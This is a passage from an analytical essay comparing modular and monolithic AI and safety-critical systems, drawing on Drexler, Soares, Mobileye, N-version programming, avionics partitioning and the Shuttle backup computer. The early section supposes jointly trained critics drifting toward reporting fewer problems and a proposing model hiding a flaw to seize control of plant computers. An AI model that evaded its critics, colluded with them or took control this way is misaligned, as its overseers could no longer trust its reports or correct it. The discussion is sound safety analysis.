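Shah expected services to arrive first because structured systems need less computing power. But he expected a single general agent to beat them at most tasks once somebody could build one. He pointed to deep learning, where end-to-end training had overtaken structured methods in vision and language and seemed to be doing so in robotics.

Drexler replies in *Role Architectures* that the "bitter lesson", which Tesla also cites, applies to how models learn and not to how people use them. He also thinks that a universal model does not imply a universal prompt. Developers can train a translation model end to end and still use it as one service among many. He had already argued in a chapter of his 2019 report that end-to-end training fits inside services.

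That seems right as long as developers train the models and then arrange them. It is less certain if they train the whole arrangement on its final result. If they reward the proposing models, critics and agents together whenever a plant opens on time, critics that raise fewer problems may earn more reward, just as a jointly trained detector can drift away from reporting real metres. Rewarding the critics separately for finding flaws would keep them useful but would give up some of the gain from joint training. This follows from how joint training works, but measuring the size of the effect would take an experiment.

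Drexler had argued that general agents would be more complicated to build than services. In a 2023 retrospective, he conceded that language models had weakened this argument "significantly (but not decisively)", because they combine many abilities in one system.

### The cost of waiting for people

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that users and markets will prefer systems that act on their own. He was criticizing Holden Karnofsky's idea of "tool AI", which only gives information, as map software suggests a route and leaves the driving to someone else. Drexler's services can act, so the essay does not directly criticize them, but part of its argument applies to any design that leaves decisions to people.

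That part rests on Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps take up more of the total time. Suppose the ammonia plant takes 1,000 days, and managers' decisions take 20 of them. Removing the managers would save 2 per cent of the time. If AI cut the other 980 days to 20, the managers' decisions would take half the time, and removing the managers would double the speed. Work with concrete and steel would probably keep the ammonia plant from speeding up that much, but a trading firm has no such limit. Gwern also cites chess played by teams of people and computers. At first the people chose most of the moves, but by about 2007 their mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided the games.

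His second argument is that acting makes a system more intelligent, because it can choose which data to learn from and which experiment to run next. He adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always match a tool by only answering questions. The proof allows the two to be equally good, and it assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. It is also a weak objection to services, which can run experiments as part of a task.

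Drexler accepts single agents for narrow jobs that require fast decisions, such as driving. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) explains why such jobs need an agent. A taxi passenger cannot specify every movement of the car, and the car has no time to consult anyone when it must avoid a crash, so people have to give it a goal with constraints and give up some control. For slower work, Drexler would keep people in charge of strategy while research on the underlying technology proceeds without waiting for them.

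Peter McCluskey, whom Hanson quotes, guessed that human checks on each subtask might delay a cure for cancer by hours or by months. He couldn't think of a realistic case in which the delay would create a strong incentive to use an agent instead, but found the cancer example "close enough to be unsettling". According to the companion site to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, AI companies are already trying to make their systems more agent-like, because users want it and it makes business sense. Drexler wrote in 2023 that he knew of no persuasive argument for the superior value of powerful single agents, but he thought somebody would probably build them.

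### One part with the whole problem inside

Soares (2022) made his objection in an imaginary conversation with Drexler, and warned that he might be misrepresenting Drexler's views. He argued that if engineers split AI into services, either every service is too limited to matter, or one of them contains enough general intelligence to bring with it the entire alignment problem, which is the difficulty of getting a system to pursue what its makers intend. In the ammonia project, that service would probably be the proposing model, if it were clever enough to invent a process no engineer had thought of.

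Drexler's position allows for such a model, since he never required the parts to be weak. He relies instead on making it hard for them to collude. Proposing models compete with each other, diverse critics compete to find flaws, and none of them remembers earlier rounds, so they have little chance to develop cooperation. Suppose a proposing model hides a flaw that would give it control of the plant's computers. If each of ten critics has an independent 30 per cent chance of reporting it, the probability that none reports it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent.

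That figure assumes that the critics are independent and can recognise the flaw. Copies of one model might all fail to report it, even without communicating. Soares's objection is strongest when the proposing model understands the new process better than any critic. Drexler would reject plans that come with poor explanations, which is sensible but may exclude some of the best plans, and it doesn't rule out good explanations that are false.

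Soares also expects general agents to improve so fast that they end the world before people with limited services can save it. Drexler argued in 2019 that strong services would exist before such agents and could help to prepare defences against them. Dai questioned whether there would be any such interval, since somebody could assemble an agent from the services as soon as they existed. By 2023 Drexler thought that general agents might be easier to develop than he had believed, which presumably leaves less time to prepare. He has acknowledged that preventing dangerous agents may require human coordination that is hard to achieve. A company that divides its own AI into bounded services does not stop a competitor from building a single general agent.

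## Whether a modular system can be shown safe with less testing

Drexler's ten critics and Mobileye's case for modules both rely on multiplying the probabilities of independent failures. In 2016 Mobileye's executives used this reasoning to argue that engineers could validate a modular car with far less testing than a car run by a single network. If they were right, that would be a very strong reason to choose modules, because the rarest failures are almost impossible to test for directly.

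### How long a test has to be

Suppose a car fails with probability ε on each trial, where a trial might be a mile or an hour of driving. It gets through *n* trials without a failure with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*n*ε). To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below ε, testers need a clean run so long that a car failing at rate ε would manage it only one time in 20:

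e^(−*n*ε) = 0.05, so *n* ≈ 3/ε.

A much shorter run is weak evidence of safety. If the allowed failure rate is ε, a car that fails twice as often would still complete 0.1/ε trials without a failure 82 per cent of the time.

In the United States, about 1.09 people die on the roads for every 100 million miles driven. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports the RAND Corporation's calculation that a self-driving car would need 275 million failure-free miles to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate is no higher. RAND's *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) puts the full range at hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, depending on what the tester wants to show. It concludes that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence before a car goes on sale.

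Measuring the death rate takes longer than showing that it is below a limit. An estimate within 20 per cent of the true value needs about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the rate above. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 400 years to cover that distance. A contributor to the thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* on a systems-safety mailing list pointed out that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover it in 14 years. However, customers would then be using those cars on public roads before the test had shown whether the cars should be there.

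Butler and Finelli, two NASA engineers, did the same calculation for aircraft control software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which means an average of 10¹⁰ hours between failures.

| Copies on test at once | Expected wait for the first failure |
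|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They add that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies, and that one failure is too few for a good estimate anyway. Software that acts rarely can be tested faster. If it makes one decision a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait falls to 1.3 years. This doesn't help much with a car, which makes many decisions a second. Littlewood writes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be claimed with scientific justification.

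### How multiplication could shorten the test

In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) accept the 1/ε limit for a single network. They think training one to that standard would take several orders of magnitude more data than the limit itself. To avoid the limit, they split an accident into events that engineers can measure separately.

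For the highway car to hit another vehicle because its detector failed, two things have to be true. The detector must miss a vehicle (call this *z*₁), and the vehicle must be in a dangerous position (*z*₂). The probability of both is

P(*z*₂) × P(*z*₁ given *z*₂).

The paper then assumes that the detector is no more likely to miss a vehicle in a dangerous position than one anywhere else. Dangerous vehicles are close, so they are easier to detect, and unusual ones such as tractors spend more time beside the road than in front of the car. Under that assumption, the probability is at most P(*z*₁) × P(*z*₂). Engineers can estimate both factors from ordinary driving, because vehicles that pose no danger, such as parked tractors, also provide data on how often the detector misses.

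A radar that works separately from the camera adds another event that has to happen before a crash. To cover cases like this, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define a failure as *c*-approximately independent of the earlier ones if they raise its probability by no more than a factor of *c*. When an accident needs *T* such failures together,

P(accident) ≤ *c*ᵀ × P(*z*₁) × P(*z*₂) × … × P(*z*_T).

With three failures at one in a million each and *c* = 1.1, the limit is 1.1³ × 10⁻¹⁸, or about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. By the paper's formula, about 16 million trials without any of the three failures would show with 95 per cent confidence that each has a probability below one in a million. Testing the complete car to 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ trials, more than 100 billion times as many.

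Now suppose the three failures always happen together, as they might if all three parts depended on one camera and the sun shone into it. Once one part fails, the other two are certain to fail, whereas each would have a one-in-a-million chance of failing if the failures were independent. So *c* is a million for both the second and third failures, and the probability that all three parts fail is 10⁻¹⁸ × 10⁶ × 10⁶ = 10⁻⁶, the same as for one part alone.

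The result therefore depends almost entirely on *c*, which the 16 million trials do not measure. To show that two one-in-a-million failures coincide with a probability of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹², testers would need nearly 3 × 10¹² trials, so experiments cannot confirm independence at these levels, though they can refute it. Butler and Finelli made this objection about backup software in 1993. In one of their examples, each version of a program fails once in 100,000 hours, so two independent versions should fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the true figure is once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would still probably produce no joint failures, and the testers might conclude that the versions were independent.

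Engineers can still have good physical reasons to believe that *c* is small, such as that a radar works in low sun. The paper's first assumption seems less secure. An overturned lorry is much more likely to be lying across the road than parked beside it, so the detector may get little practice on the vehicles it most needs to detect. Busy traffic also weakens the argument, because there is nearly always a vehicle close ahead, so P(*z*₂) is not small.

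### Chains, and accidents in which every module worked

Failure probabilities multiply only when a crash requires every module to fail. In the basic highway car, an error in any one of the three modules may be enough to cause a crash. If each module fails one time in a million, the chain fails about three times in a million. To bring the chain back to one in a million, engineers have to make each module three times as reliable and run about three times as many trials on each, though those trials may be much cheaper than driving the whole car, as with the parked lorry and the rangefinder.

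The 2016 paper allows for this. It divides the car into protective functions, such as avoiding other vehicles and avoiding pedestrians, and writes *g*₁ to *g*ₖ for their failures. Its limit for the whole car is

P(car fails) ≤ 2 × [P(*g*₁) + … + P(*g*ₖ)] + P(car fails although every function worked).

The failure probabilities of the separate functions add up. The sum stays small only if each function has enough backups that multiplying their failure probabilities gives a small number. The reduction in testing therefore comes from redundancy, which does not require modules. A chain of modules without backups would not allow this multiplication, but two monolithic networks that used different sensors would allow it if they failed independently.

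The last term in the formula covers accidents in which nothing failed. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a tyre that suddenly explodes and assume that the probability of such events is close enough to zero. But the possible pedestrian between the parked vans belongs here too, since the detector and the planner may both have met their specifications. So does the ladder sliding off a lorry, which illustrated approximation error in Mobileye's bias-variance argument. Engineers can estimate this term only by driving the whole car, not by testing the modules, so the 1/ε limit applies again. If this term is one in ten million, reducing the others to 10⁻¹⁸ makes no practical difference.

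### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The best-known evidence on whether separately built parts fail independently comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification. All the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority answer. Advocates in aviation and nuclear power assumed that the versions would rarely fail together.

Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave the same specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss the project with each other. The program had to read simulated radar echoes, evaluate 15 mostly geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random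 tests to enter the experiment. The tests were different for each version so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared its 241 outputs for each input with those of a reference program.

The students had written good programs. Six versions never failed, and the average failure rate was about 700 in a million. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened on 1,255 inputs, and eight versions failed together on two of them.

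About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. This made one program fail 231 times and another fail 37 times, always on inputs where the first also failed. The shared faults found in the first analysis all involved students from both universities, so a common teacher could not explain them. Knight and Leveson also did not blame the specification, which other researchers had already used and corrected. They thought it more likely that some parts of the problem were harder, and when they asked the students which parts had given them trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar.

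### The dispute over the experiment

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and his former students. They described the experiment as a casual classroom exercise with a six-page specification and inadequate testing. They also pointed to their own study, in which six teams each used a different programming language. Only one pair was identical among the 82 faults removed before those programs were accepted.

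In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson pointed out that the UCLA study had counted identical faults without testing whether failures coincided. In their own experiment, different faults in unrelated parts of two programs had sometimes made both fail on the same inputs. They also argued that the 64-page UCLA specification dictated so much of the design that the six programs were practically the same.

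Knight and Leveson's strongest reply to their critics was a NASA study of 20 programs from four universities. It used development methods close to those at UCLA, and one of the critics was on its team, yet it also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson seem to have won that argument. But all of these studies used students and small programs, and Knight and Leveson had warned that many faults in large modular systems occur in the connections between components, which their experiment did not cover.

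Voting did help, since groups of three versions failed on about 40 inputs in a million, compared with 700 for one version. But the published failure counts imply that if the versions had failed independently, the groups would have failed on only about one input in a million. Voting cut the failure rate by a factor of about 17, while the independence model predicted a factor of more than 600. An engineer who relied on that model would have thought the system nearly 40 times safer than it was.

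One critic of Knight and Leveson argued that a system that takes a majority vote among several versions of a program produces a wrong result only if the versions make the same error, since different errors leave no majority. They replied that producing no answer is also a failure. That is right for a program that has to keep an aircraft flying, but the objection has some force for cars, because a slow-moving car can often stop when the versions disagree.

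### Errors that AI models share

Coding agents, which are language models that write and test software, have made the experiment easy to repeat. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to agents built on 23 models and asked each for the program in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometric mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they computed the circle that passes through all three. For a long, thin triangle, that circle can be much larger than the smallest one that contains the points.

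Voting among three programs gave good protection against one unusually bad program but almost none against a mistake that most of the faulty programs shared. Ron and colleagues are optimistic because voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the 387. At the 95th percentile, groups of three still failed 419 times, compared with 429 for single programs.

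In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs written by twelve models for 224 problems, so their results do not rely on one specification. If two programs each fail 6 of 30 tests, they should share 6 × 6 / 30 = 1.2 failures on average by chance. About 66 per cent of pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would explain, and the share rose to 72 per cent on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size. A vote among five programs increased reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 per cent of the gain expected if their failures were independent. When all five came from the same model, the vote achieved only 24 per cent of that expected gain. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, which gives little support to Drexler's hope that different prompts can make critics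 diverse.

The pattern also appears outside programming. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, although at least one of the models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. The rate of shared wrong answers depends partly on how tempting the wrong options are. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a measure that accounts for this by comparing how often each pair of models agrees on wrong answers with how often other models agree on the same ones.

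In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people. A surprising event makes everyone wrong in the same direction, so some correlation is unavoidable, but this affects people's forecasts too.

It is unclear whether better models will fail more independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agreed on wrong answers more often when they were more accurate or came from the same developer. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures. Both results may be correct, because the first study looked at which wrong option a model picks and the second at which tests a program fails. Either way, an engineer should not assume that three good models provide three independent checks.

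### Cameras against radar and lidar

None of these experiments compared a camera with a radar, whose failures are more plausibly independent because the two sensors work on different physical principles. Mobileye built its design around this idea. Shashua's 2020 Mobileye post, *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale*, describes one complete driving system that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar. He compares them to an iPhone and an Android phone in the same pocket, where the probability of both crashing at once is roughly the product of their separate crash probabilities.

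The post calculates how reliable the pair must be. American drivers have an accident with injuries about once in 50,000 hours. A fleet of 100,000 robotaxis that were ten times as safe, each driving five hours a day, would still have one every day. Shashua therefore wanted robotaxis to be 1,000 times as safe as American drivers, with one such accident in 50 million hours. Demonstrating that directly would take about 150 million hours of driving without one. If the two systems' failures are independent from hour to hour, each system needs to fail only once in about 7,000 hours, and 21,000 hours without a failure would be enough to show that.

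But the two systems can fail for the same reason, just as both phones would lose their signal in the same tunnel. Heavy snow affects both cameras and lidar, and the two systems follow the same rules for deciding what to do. If 1 per cent of the camera system's failures coincide with a failure of the other system, the pair fails once in about 700,000 hours. That is a worthwhile gain, 100 times better than either system alone, but the target is 70 times higher. The post does not report how often the two systems failed together.

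Direct testing becomes practical if the safety target is less demanding. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, require a failure rate no higher than that of human drivers. For accidents with injuries, showing this would take about 150,000 hours of driving without one, which 100 cars driving continuously would cover in about two months. They consider this standard insufficient and add a duty to eliminate unreasonable risks, but no number of test hours can show that this duty has been met.

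Multiplying is better justified when one of the two parts is simple. Suppose engineers have proved a small checker correct and estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance that it still contains a fault. Any such fault would be present on every drive. An accident happens only if the learned core fails and the checker is faulty. If the core fails once in 100,000 hours, the expected accident rate is at most 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁸ per hour, and engineers don't have to measure how often the two fail together. The 1 in 1,000 is a judgement, though, and if the checker is faulty, the true rate could be as high as the core's failure rate. The calculation also assumes that the checker gets correct measurements. Even so, this is probably the best version of the multiplication argument, and it supports using one simple, separate part more than it supports dividing the whole car into modules.

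It also fits a more realistic view of what testing is for. Another contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, who co-wrote a follow-up to the RAND study, asks how much test driving adds to the confidence engineers already had. Engineers know something about a car before they put it on the road, and a proof about the checker would be part of that prior evidence.

### Fixing rare cases one at a time

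Tesla's alternative is to let a large fleet find the rare failures and then retrain the network on them. In their May 2024 essay, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz estimated how long that would take. They imagined a network with 1,000 unsolved rare cases, each with a probability of one in a billion per hour of driving, which together cause one failure in a million hours. To reach Mobileye's target of one failure in 10 million hours, engineers would have to fix 900 of them. A million cars driving an hour a day would encounter one case a day, so they estimated that the work would take around three years.

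At one case a day, 900 fixes would take about two and a half years. But the cars would not keep meeting one a day, because every fix leaves fewer cases to find. With *k* cases left, the average wait for the next is 1,000/*k* days, so the last of the 900 takes almost ten days. The total is

1,000/1,000 + 1,000/999 + … + 1,000/101 ≈ 2,298 days,

or 6.3 years. This still assumes, as the essay does, that every fix works and never creates a new problem. If one attempt in five failed, the total would be nearly eight years.

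The slowdown strengthens Mobileye's point, but the size of the fleet matters just as much. At Tesla's claimed 4.4 million hours a day, the same 900 fixes would take about 17 months. The example does not clearly favour modules, since a modular car also has rare cases, although one improvement to its detector might remove many of them at once.

Butler and Finelli found a similar slowdown in data from six real programs. One program failed on nearly every input at first, but on fewer than one in 1,000 after the first few bugs were removed. Extending the trend, they calculated that the program would need 23 fixes to reach aviation standards and that the last bug alone would take 340,000 years to appear.

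The answer depends most on how the rare cases are distributed. Suppose there are a million cases, each with a probability of one in a trillion per hour. The million cars would again meet one a day at first, but fixing nine tenths of the cases would take about 6,300 years. Engineers could tell the two situations apart fairly early, because after a year of fixes failures would have fallen by about 30 per cent in the earlier example and by less than a tenth of 1 per cent in this one.

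## How aviation, spaceflight and nuclear power made the choice

Long before anyone sold a learned driving system, designers of aircraft, spacecraft and reactors had to meet failure limits that no test could confirm, so they relied partly on architecture. They decided which functions could share a computer, how different a backup had to be from the main system, and which way data could flow. None of their systems learned from data, so their experience can't settle whether a learned model should have internal boundaries. But most of the evidence comes from regulators, government engineers and researchers working for them, who were not selling any of the designs.

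### One computer for each function

In a federated design, each function of an aircraft's automation has its own computers. The autopilot has one set and the autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, has another. The functions exchange data but share almost nothing else. *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (Rushby, 1999), a report for the FAA and NASA, explains that this arrangement inherently contains faults, because a fault in one function has few ways to reach the others.

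The obvious disadvantage is the amount of hardware. A large airliner of the time could have 50 processors among its major functions, and each processor added weight and needed power and cooling. Designers installed at least four copies for the primary flight controls, three for the autopilot and two for flight management. Even so, one faulty processor could keep the aircraft on the ground, because a spare in one function could not replace a failed processor in another.

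Suppose five functions each need three working computers before take-off. To be able to leave after any single failure, a federated aircraft has to carry a fourth computer for every function, or 20 in all. If any computer can run any function, 16 are enough. (In 1999, the shared systems in service could assign functions to processors only at start-up, not in flight.)

Rushby thought that dividing control between separate systems also harmed safety, and that people overlooked this. Thrust and the angle of the nose both affect an aircraft's speed and climb, but the autothrottle managed thrust, the autopilot managed the nose angle, and no higher function coordinated them. He quoted an engineer who said the two constantly upset each other, especially in turbulence. On older Boeing 747s, the remedy was to switch the autopilot to holding altitude. The 757 and 767 introduced a new mode for changing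 altitude, but its logic could fail in certain situations, and in a number of incidents it did not properly carry out the pilot's command. Rushby considered the division one cause of the complicated modes that confuse pilots. Such confusion has contributed to numerous fatal crashes.

The separation of thrust control from pitch control is evidence that more separation is not always safer. Thrust and pitch affect each other too strongly to be what Simon called "nearly decomposable". The boundary between them stopped computer faults from spreading but made the aircraft harder to fly well, and Rushby attributed its position largely to historical accident. Tesla's engineers removed the boundary when they faced a similar problem, whereas Rushby wanted engineers to divide the functions differently and still keep faults from spreading between them.

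### Sharing a computer without sharing its faults

The alternative, integrated modular avionics, runs several functions on one shared computer system with built-in spare hardware. The name is confusing because the more integrated design is the one called "modular", which refers to standard computing units that many functions can use. Both designs are modular in that their functions are specified separately and have agreed interfaces, but only the integrated one makes those functions share hardware.

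Sharing hardware gives faults new ways to spread. A function stuck in a loop can block others from using the processor, and one that writes to the wrong address can overwrite another's data. Rushby gives two examples from spacecraft. Phobos 1 failed after a keyboard buffer overflowed into the memory of a critical flight-control function. Clementine failed when a software fault sent garbage over a shared data line, and an attached device interpreted it as a command to fire all the thrusters without limit.

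Partitioning means using hardware and software to restore fault containment inside a shared computer. Rushby's "Gold Standard" is that a partitioned system should contain faults just as well as an ideal system in which each function has its own processor and private lines to the others. An alternative version is that software in one partition must not affect the behaviour or performance of software in another. Rushby credits the reasoning behind this version to engineers at Collins, an avionics company.

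That version is more useful to a supplier, who can develop an autopilot on the real computer with the other partitions empty or filled with simple stand-ins that supply data. The autopilot must then run exactly the same once the real functions are there. Functions do send each other data on purpose, so only unintended effects should count as violations of the rule.

Regulators demand less evidence for less important functions, so even certified software may still contain faults. Without partitions, a fault in a minor program could bring down a critical one, so every program on the computer would have to meet the standard of the most critical. Rushby points out that this discourages engineers from adding helpful but inessential software, such as continuous self-tests or advisory messages to the pilot.

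### Dividing memory and time

A partitioned computer has to keep functions apart in memory and in time. To keep them apart in memory, the processor checks every address a function uses against a table of the locations that function may read or write. Only the kernel can change the table. To pass the airspeed to the autopilot, the air-data function writes the number to a small area of memory that the autopilot can read. Each pair of functions needs a separate area so that a third function cannot overwrite the message.

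To stop one partition from using another's processor time, the kernel can give each a fixed slot in a repeating schedule. Suppose the autopilot gets 20 milliseconds in every 100. If flight management gets stuck in a loop during its own slot, a timer returns control to the kernel when the slot ends, and the autopilot still starts on time. Flight management can still disrupt the autopilot if it leaves a device they share in an inconsistent state. Rushby therefore recommends that a separate partition own each shared device and handle every request to it.

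The schedule makes timing predictable but wastes some processor time. A calculation that needs 50 milliseconds of computing will finish 210 milliseconds after it starts, because the autopilot has to wait for its third slot even if the other partitions are idle. If an event occurs just after a slot ends, the autopilot can't respond for 80 milliseconds. Shorter, more frequent slots would reduce that wait, but each switch takes time because the kernel must save one partition's state and load the next. In 1999, companies were developing processors that could switch about 1,000 times a second, with switching taking up 5 to 10 per cent of their capacity.

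ARINC 653 is the industry standard for the interface between functions and a computer partitioned in this way, and it specifies the separation that the operating system must provide. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, quotes a warning against treating compliance with the standard as assurance of robust partitioning.

Part of the remaining problem was deciding who had to prove what. As Rushby noted in *Modular Certification* (2001), authorities certified an aircraft as a whole and had no established basis for certifying a piece of software separately. DO-297, which the standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE published in 2005, assigns separate roles to the supplier of the computing platform, the suppliers of the applications, the integrator who combines them, and the company applying for certification. Suppliers qualify their parts to an agreed level, and the integrator uses those results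 in the case for certifying the whole aircraft.

Experience with the Airbus A380 and Boeing 787 helped shape that guidance. On the 787, one shared system supports functions as different as flight controls, hydraulics, fuel and cabin services. Thales, which supplied avionics for the A380, claimed significant improvements in size, weight, reliability and maintainability. Some improvement is easy to believe, because sharing removes so much duplicate hardware, but the claim comes from a seller and gives no figure for the savings.

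### Neural networks in a partitioned computer

Partitioning transfers directly to a car whose learned core and checker share a computer. If the network stops responding or writes to the wrong address, the checker keeps its memory and time slot. The researchers in Pisa used a hypervisor in this way. A network of fixed size also suits a fixed time slot because its running time hardly varies. Engineers could put less critical software, such as a voice assistant, on the same computer without verifying it to the standard required for the brakes.

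Partitions, like the small kernel, let through a wrong answer in the right format. Rushby expected each aircraft function to detect and tolerate bad data from the others. This is feasible for airspeeds and altitudes, which have known limits, but harder when a detector fails to report a pedestrian.

The supplier's test with empty partitions does not work for stages that engineers train together. A stand-in for the air-data function only has to supply plausible airspeeds, but UniAD's planning stage takes learned vectors, and no specification defines a plausible vector. DiVito (1998) wrote the requirements for partitioning as a formal mathematical model and tried it on three candidate designs. This was possible because "no unintended effect on another partition" has an exact meaning, but nobody can define "recognising a pedestrian" that precisely.

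### Four identical computers and a fifth

The Space Shuttle's designers already had plenty of duplicate hardware, but they worried that a single software mistake could make all of it fail at once.

NASA wanted the Shuttle to keep all its functions after one failure and return safely after a second. Voting takes three computers, so the Shuttle needed four to have a voting group left after the first failure. During critical phases, all four ran identical software. Garman (1981), who was deputy chief of NASA's Spacecraft Software Division, explains in *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* that voting protects against a broken computer, but a serious bug could have stopped all four together during a launch or landing.

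In 1976, NASA's project chose to put different software in a fifth computer, rather than rely only on making the software in the other four as reliable as possible. A review panel had decided that the first flight tests needed a backup, because the scheme that kept the four computers in step was complex and the pilots had no direct manual control.

The fifth computer was the same model as the others. Rockwell wrote the fifth computer's software in California, while IBM wrote the primary software in Houston. The two teams used different operating systems but the same requirements, programming language and compiler. A mistake in the requirements could therefore have affected all five computers. Knight and Leveson later found that even programmers who work separately tend to make mistakes in the same places.

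Normally the backup only monitored the data moving between the primary computers and the rest of the Shuttle, so that it would have the vehicle's current state if the astronauts switched to it. They could not switch back, and they had to decide quickly because the backup relied on the primary computers to request data from the sensors. Without those requests, its data soon went out of date.

The backup was designed to contain faults by keeping out bad data, so it ignored any data line on which it detected an unexpected request. This behavior contributed to the delay of the first launch.

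### The start time that seemed to have passed

The primary software always ran its most important task first and interrupted the others, while the backup gave each task a fixed time slot, much as a partitioned aircraft computer does. The primary team tied almost all of its repeating tasks to a common cycle counter so that the backup could predict when data requests would occur. One of the few exceptions was the task that collected commands sent from the ground.

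When the first primary computer started, its software used the current time to calculate when its cycle should begin, so that the cycle lined up with the Shuttle's telemetry. Computers that each read a clock get slightly different times, so the primary software instead took the time from the first entry in its queue of scheduled tasks, which was the same on all the computers. On the first computer, the queue was supposed to be empty, in which case the software read the real clock.

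About two years before the launch, programmers had started using a common routine to prepare the data lines just before this calculation. The routine contained a short delay, which put an entry in the queue. At first this did no harm, because the entry was close to the real time. About a year later, someone made the delay slightly longer to fix an unrelated processor overload. From then on, the calculation had a 1 in 67 chance of going wrong when the first computer started.

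In an example with invented numbers, a 40-millisecond cycle should begin 10 milliseconds from now. The queue entry is 12 milliseconds ahead of the real time, so the software calculates that the start time passed 2 milliseconds ago. It moves the start to the next cycle, 50 milliseconds from now. Nearly every task then runs one cycle late, and the few unconverted tasks, which run on time, seem early.

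This happened about 30 hours before the planned launch on 10 April 1981. Nobody noticed until 20 minutes before the scheduled lift-off, when the crew and technicians switched on the backup computer. It detected unexpected requests on two of the four groups of lines that carried critical flight data, ignored both groups, and could not synchronise with the other computers. NASA's *40 Years Ago* records that managers called off the attempt and prepared for another two days later.

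Engineers first suspected the backup, because the primary software had been running perfectly. By that afternoon they understood most of the problem. They restarted the computers on Friday night, checked that the timing was right, and launched on Sunday. An IBM analyst worked out the full cause about eight hours after the launch.

By the 3/ε rule, testers would need about 200 fresh starts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault that occurs in 1 in 67 of them. But a fresh start took substantial resources, so most simulations began from a saved point, which skipped the calculation. One laboratory apparently encountered the fault about four months before the flight. Garman suggests it was not pursued because testers would have been tempted to try again, and the fault would not have come back.

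### What the fifth computer was worth

The fault was in the Shuttle's primary software, which had run well for more than a day despite it. The launch was late because the primary and backup programs did not work together. Garman reported that people on the project still argued about whether the backup had made the Shuttle more reliable than letting the primary software mature alone would have, although almost everyone on the primary team felt more comfortable having the backup.

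The later record doesn't settle the argument. Orr (2015) reviewed errors in the primary software that could have destroyed the vehicle and killed its crew. After flights resumed following the loss of Challenger, nobody found another such error in software that had already flown. This suggests that the primary software became very good, but it doesn't show how much the backup contributed. NASA's decision was probably still reasonable, because in 1976 nobody could know how good the primary software would become, and a two-day delay is minor compared with losing the Shuttle.

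In a car with a learned core and a hand-written checker, the two programs differ more than Rockwell's and IBM's did on the Shuttle. This is an advantage, because a mistake in the core's training data need not appear in the checker. But the Shuttle's backup relied on the primary computers to request its data, and a checker that gets its list of vehicles from the core has a similar weakness. If the checker ignores suspicious data, as the backup did, it is protected from corruption but has less information about the road.

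The Shuttle case also shows how much trouble a small change can cause. Someone changed one number in a routine that seemed unrelated to the backup. *STS-1 Failure to Sync*, Garman's later account, blames "change" for the delay, and in 1981 he had asked researchers for better ways to modify software reliably. Retraining a network can change every weight at once, so engineers would have to test the core and the checker together after every update, beginning each test from a cold start, as the car would.

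The Shuttle differs from a driverless car in two ways. Trained astronauts decided when to switch to the backup, whereas a driverless car needs an automatic monitor, which can itself be wrong. IBM's analyst could also trace the failure to a single constant, but when a neural network brakes too late, there may be no such specific cause to find.

### A reactor whose backup was too closely connected

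Nuclear regulators require the systems that protect a plant when something goes wrong to be independent of the systems that run it in normal conditions. The normal controls can themselves fail, and the protection systems must still work when they do. In 2009, regulators in Britain, France and Finland decided that a new reactor, the EPR, did not meet this requirement.

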